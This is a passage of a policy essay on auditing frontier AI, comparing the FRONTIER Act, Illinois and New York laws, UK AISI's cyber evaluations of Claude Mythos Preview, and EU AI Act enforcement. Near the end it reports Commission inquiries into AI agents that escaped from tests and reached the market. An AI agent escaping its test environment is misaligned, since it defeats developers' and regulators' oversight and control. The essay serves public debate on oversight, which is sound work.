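Unlike OpenAI's agreements and the White House Accord, a mandate applies to developers that would otherwise refuse an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that denied an auditor access could face a penalty of up to $1m a day, or $365m over a year. The largest developers could afford that, so the court's power to order them to comply may matter more.

A law can also require a developer to buy the deep audit that protects outsiders, even when its customers would not pay for it. But the law must describe the deep audit well enough to exclude the quick one, and Illinois's requirement to check a developer's own framework may not do so.

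Advocates of mandates also want reports that readers can compare. Every New York audit calculates the impact ratio with the same formula, so its results are easier to compare than those of audits that check each company's own promises. The FRONTIER Act would set federal minimum requirements for frameworks and one standard for acceptable risk. But each IVO would propose its own tests and metrics, so reports on developers with different IVOs might be hard to compare. Fathom sees this variety as a strength, because competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress.

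### Objections and replies

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, says lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures and against what standard. He suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act requires compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" methods, but hardly any such methods exist for frontier AI.

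Complete standards could take a long time to develop, though, and American company audits became compulsory before the profession required auditors to inspect a client's inventory. Auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and the FRONTIER Act allows standards for harder questions to develop through the licensing of IVOs. This seems a good enough reason to require compliance audits before standards are complete. It is less convincing for IVO assessments, which would ask auditors to judge catastrophic risks that nobody can yet measure well. New York City had an exact measure from the beginning and still got few audits.

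Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small employers. To fall under the bill, a developer must have spent $1bn on AI over three years, and three yearly audits at $1m each would come to 0.3 per cent of that. Giving auditors access may cost more than the audits themselves, because staff have to find records and answer questions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the June draft. Different rules in each state would add to the cost, which is Schruers's main argument for a single national standard.

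Critics also fear that companies will satisfy the wording of a law without becoming safer. New York's experience supports them, since an employer there can comply by publishing one set of ratios, however bad, and changing nothing. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem with a second check. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, the IVO judges whether a framework would be adequate if followed, while the auditor certifies that the company follows it. A developer with a weak framework could pass the compliance audit, the only check Illinois requires, but fail the IVO's review.

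The shortage of auditors is a harder problem to solve. Apollo needs six people at OpenAI to cover one kind of misbehaviour, whereas an IVO would have to cover everything from theft to internal governance and report every six months. Supporters expect guaranteed demand to attract people to the field, and the bill lets IVOs subcontract to specialists. It also delays the first assessments until a year after the government licenses an IVO with room for a client. But licensing one small IVO with room for one client would start that year for every very large developer. Unless more firms qualified before it ended, the other developers could be legally obliged to hire an auditor that had no room for them.

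### New York's gaps in the newer laws

| What went wrong in New York | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decided privately that the law did not apply | Revenue threshold; large developers register with the state | Revenue and spending thresholds; public list of registered developers |
| A bad result required no change | Audit checks compliance with the framework requirements | IVO recommends changes; the government can restrict a model in an emergency |
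| The law left access to the auditor and the employer | Rules on access and trade secrets | Right to records, systems and staff, subject to security rules |
| The city relied on complaints and found little | Attorney general receives every report | Commerce Department receives IVO reports directly and can order repeats |

Both newer laws should avoid New York's worst problem. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their revenue is much easier to establish than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. A developer could still dispute how much computing power it used to train a model, which outsiders cannot easily measure. But if a well-known developer published no audit, officials would notice within weeks and could ask why.

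The Comptroller's staff could find missing audits in New York by looking at company websites, but officials will find it much harder to tell whether a published audit was thorough. To identify a shallow audit of a frontier developer, an official would need to see the auditor's working papers and understand what the auditor should have tested. The FRONTIER Act gives federal officials access to an IVO's supporting materials on request, but they would need their own engineers to make use of them.

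## Testing by public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute and the European Commission

Governments need their own engineers to check other people's audits of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has employed such engineers since 2023, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but by late November it was publicly known only to have asked developers questions. Who does the testing and whether it is compulsory are separate choices, as the first section noted.

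### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release, and gave AISI early access. AISI had to find out whether the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. It could make that comparison because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023, according to *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

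The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment.

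Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the two versions had been equally good and their nine combined successes on The Last Ones had been split between them at random, the newer one would have got six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much.

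AISI acknowledged that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It published the results with advice on basic precautions, such as installing security updates promptly. A hospital can follow that advice without paying for it, so a private tester would struggle to recover the cost of the work, which taxpayers cover in AISI's case.

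AISI carried out an evaluation, not an audit. It set no pass mark, and its published results don't cover how well Anthropic protects the model from theft or what Anthropic's own staff do with it.

### When AISI cannot get a model

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

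In September AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

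On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said AISI was testing the latest models again, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but added that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

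If a developer refuses, AISI can negotiate, or wait until the model is released and test it as any customer can, with the safeguards on. It can't do even that if the developer doesn't offer the model in Britain. If Politico's report is right, the developer's own government can also obstruct testing, so even a developer that wants British tests may be unable to have them.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It wants a separate regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House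 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The government has so far proposed something smaller, an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it tabled on 19 October (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, by contrast, describes a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. On his reading, AISI would still have no right to see a model before release. Much will depend on the secondary legislation the government has promised.

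### Which audits a public body should do itself

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, make the most detailed case for government testers. They compared nine existing audit systems, eight of them American:

- the safety of civil aircraft, medical software and radio devices,
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors,
- company accounts and financial securities, and
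- large online platforms, for which they used the European Union's rules.

The paper divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and identifies who does each part. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues think four features explain most of the difference in how much auditing public bodies do. Public bodies do more when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks are poorly understood, when claims are expensive to verify, and when the auditor has to see sensitive information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also do more where a few companies dominate the industry, because there are fewer audits to carry out.

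From this they derive a procedure for deciding who should do an audit.

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor has to be independent of the company, which means a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build up, the staff, skills and access. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits to do and little secret material to see.
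3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

For frontier AI, the procedure involves public bodies directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Hadfield and Clark would let licensed private firms do much of that work. Stein and colleagues would have a private market provide audits of a developer's governance, most audits of its security, and standard benchmark tests that need only a model's answers. The public body would accredit those auditors, set quality standards and penalise poor work. Officials could also keep a pool of auditors and assign them by expertise, so that developers would not choose their own.

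The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is limited. The paper records who does the auditing in each industry but, as it acknowledges, does not measure whether the audits work. It counts aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, yet the American aviation regulator left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, so copying aviation would not necessarily make AI safer.

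The ratings also don't settle where AI ranks among the nine industries. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on a longer list of features. Company accounts averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could average between 1.7 and 2.86, depending mostly on how dangerous one thinks it is. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore accept the method and still conclude that private auditors should do nearly everything.

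Leaving security audits to private firms is harder to justify by the study's own reasoning, because an auditor who examines how a developer guards its models learns how they could be stolen. Stein and colleagues allow for this by excepting "certain kinds of security audits", but they don't say which. For a frontier developer, the exception may cover the most important audits.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

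Some tests are hard for a private market to supply. A tester can't judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a nerve agent without knowing which steps are right, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. A private firm can hire experts who hold security clearances, but only a government can grant the clearances and share the secret material.

A full report of the results can also be dangerous, because it would tell readers which questions produce useful answers and how to get round the safeguards. If test questions leak into a later model's training data, that model may do well on the test without having the ability it measures. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest requiring security clearances for anyone who tests the internals of highly capable models.

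Secrecy makes these tests an extreme credence good, because the public learns the verdict but cannot examine the evidence. A second cleared team could repeat the test and report whether it agreed, as the engineering colleges did for pollution tests in Gujarat. Outsiders would then have some reason to trust the verdict without seeing the questions.

### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of staff. They counted the people who do audit work at existing regulators and scaled each count to a $25bn industry, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

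| What the public body oversees | Audit staff | Staff scaled to a $25bn industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

These estimates depend mostly on the scaling by industry size. The scaling multiplies the 40 nuclear staff by at least 31, because their industry is much smaller than $25bn, and divides the 1,200 medical staff by at least six, because theirs is much larger. If AI revenue quadrupled while the same five companies built the frontier models, every figure in the last column would quadruple, although there would be no more developers to audit. The figure for company accounts can hardly include the inspectors of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, who examine every large audit firm each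 year. Stein and colleagues call the estimate simplistic and note that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits.

The published figure of "hundreds" of people seems about right for continuous testing, even though the method behind it is weak. A direct count can start from the assumption that investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. If a public body examined five developers for four threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a team of 12 for each, it would need 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people, or 120 if each team could cover two developers a year.

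The EU planned for a smaller staff. In February 2024, when the Commission opened its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, it expected to employ about 100 people there, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. They would write guidelines and codes as well as monitor compliance.

### What European law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to look for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have more time to comply for models already on the market, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

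A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories are expected to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to their own tests. Developers can do without outsiders if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Those who find none must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

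Both exceptions leave much to the developer, which compares the model with the earlier one and searches for auditors. Because auditors are scarce, a claim that the search failed is quite believable. Even when outsiders test the model, the developer chooses them.

ECO reports in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described the use of outside testers for very capable models as an obligation under the Act. The Act itself requires evaluations, but the more specific request for outside testers comes from the code. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers may comply without signing the code if they meet its aims another way. A developer might therefore argue that its own tests are enough, and no court has yet ruled on the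 point.

### The Commission's powers and first questions

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1m.

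The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models already in use. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

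In October the press reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers doubted that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that interpretation, the Commission could act after an escape but would have trouble requiring an inspection beforehand, when an inspection could still prevent the harm.

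On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers do not always know what their own agents are doing. She described a formal investigation as a possible next step, so the October inquiry had apparently consisted of questions.

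In an open letter later that month, campaigners and researchers urged European leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission says it is building secure test environments for this purpose.

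### Staff, speed and political pressure

AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted top technical staff. Critics of public testing say that governments cannot hire the people they need. In October the British government promised AISI another £120m, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If half of that went on staff at £150,000 a year each, it would pay for 100 people for four years. Britain could then approach the number that continuous testing seems to need, though developers could offer those people more.

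A government tester can be quick when the developer cooperates, despite public bodies' reputation for slowness. AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview within about five weeks of its announcement. The Commission has been slower, since its powers took effect a year after the duties they enforce.

Smith blames regulation for delaying access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no law requiring audits of frontier models, so compulsory audits cannot explain its 7 per cent. At most, they might explain some of the difference between Britain and the EU.

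Political pressure is the most serious of these objections. Like METR, AISI doesn't need developers' money but does need their cooperation, and a harsh public report could make it harder to get access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry, but it would not stop a minister who wants investment from pressuring the testers, or another government from defending its companies.

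Under the parliamentary committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable and answer to Parliament for those decisions, AISI would supply the evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the rules. If AISI were free to publish its results, ministers who ignored a bad one would at least have to do so openly.

Having testers in several countries gives some further protection, because one government cannot easily silence them all. About ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI. But if the American government did block every foreign tester in September, those bodies would have lost access along with AISI, and only American testers could have examined the new models.
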